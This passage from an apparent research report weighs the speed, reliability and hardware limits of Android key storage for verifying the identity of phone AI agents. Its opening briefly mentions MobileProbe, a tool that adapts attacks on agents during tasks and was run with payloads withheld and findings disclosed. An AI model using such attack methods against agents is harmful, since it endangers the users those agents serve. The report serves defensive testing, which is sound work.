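Automated tools can do part of this work. *MobileProbe* adapts its attacks to the agent's progress through a task. The researchers ran it on isolated virtual devices with no real accounts, kept the attack payloads private, and reported the problems to the tested agents' developers before publishing. A test of identity should take the same precautions but would also need some physical phones, because an emulated phone normally has no real TEE to protect its keys.

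### The cost on a real phone

Zou and colleagues acknowledge that attestation adds delay to Aura but don't measure the delay. Because Aura ran on a simulated device, its 69-second average cannot show how long the checks would take on a real phone.

Measurements of Android's key storage suggest that the speed of ordinary signing would not be a serious obstacle. *KeyDroid* (Blessing, Anderson and Beresford, 2025) compared common cryptographic operations in software and in protected hardware. The trusted execution environment (TEE) was noticeably slower than software only for data larger than about 5 megabytes, and a payment request is far smaller.

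StrongBox, which keeps keys in a secure processor separate from the main one, was much slower, taking more than nine seconds to generate a key pair on a Google Pixel 8. This might be acceptable once, when the user installs an agent, but creating a separate key for each of 20 apps to prevent tracking would take about three minutes.

A tester also has to check whether the key is stored in hardware. Blessing and colleagues explain that Android's key storage uses software if the phone has no suitable hardware, unless the developer adds a check. A fast result might therefore come from a phone that protects the key only in software.

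Reliability could be a bigger problem than speed. *DroidCCT* (Moghimi, Mihai and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from March to May 2024 on cryptographic operations on roughly 600 million Android devices. About 0.1% of attempts to generate the kind of key an agent credential might use failed. At that rate, if 100 million people installed an agent, key generation would fail on the first attempt for about 100,000 of them, though a retry might work for many.

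Signing with such a key failed about 0.04% of the time, but the failures were concentrated on certain devices with faulty software. After Moghimi and colleagues excluded the groups with unusually high error rates, signing failed less than 0.001% of the time. Most users would never notice a problem, but a few might have an agent that often could not prove its identity. The test should report results for each phone model, because an average over all phones would hide this difference.

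Some phones also produced weak signatures. *DroidCCT* found signatures containing zeros, and the chip maker Unisoc then confirmed a vulnerability in its latest TEE software. The study also reports poorly generated random values on some devices. These can be worse than a failed signature because they can sometimes let an outsider work out the private key and impersonate the agent without breaking into the phone.

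Nearly all of the more expensive phones in the study had a TEE or StrongBox, but about 7% of the cheapest group had neither. Aura's kernel needs a TEE, so those phones could run its agents only with weaker protection, or not at all. The data came through Google's services, which most phones sold in China lack, so it is weak evidence about the phones that run Doubao. A phone maker in China would have to measure its own models, including the cheapest, before requiring a hardware-backed credential.
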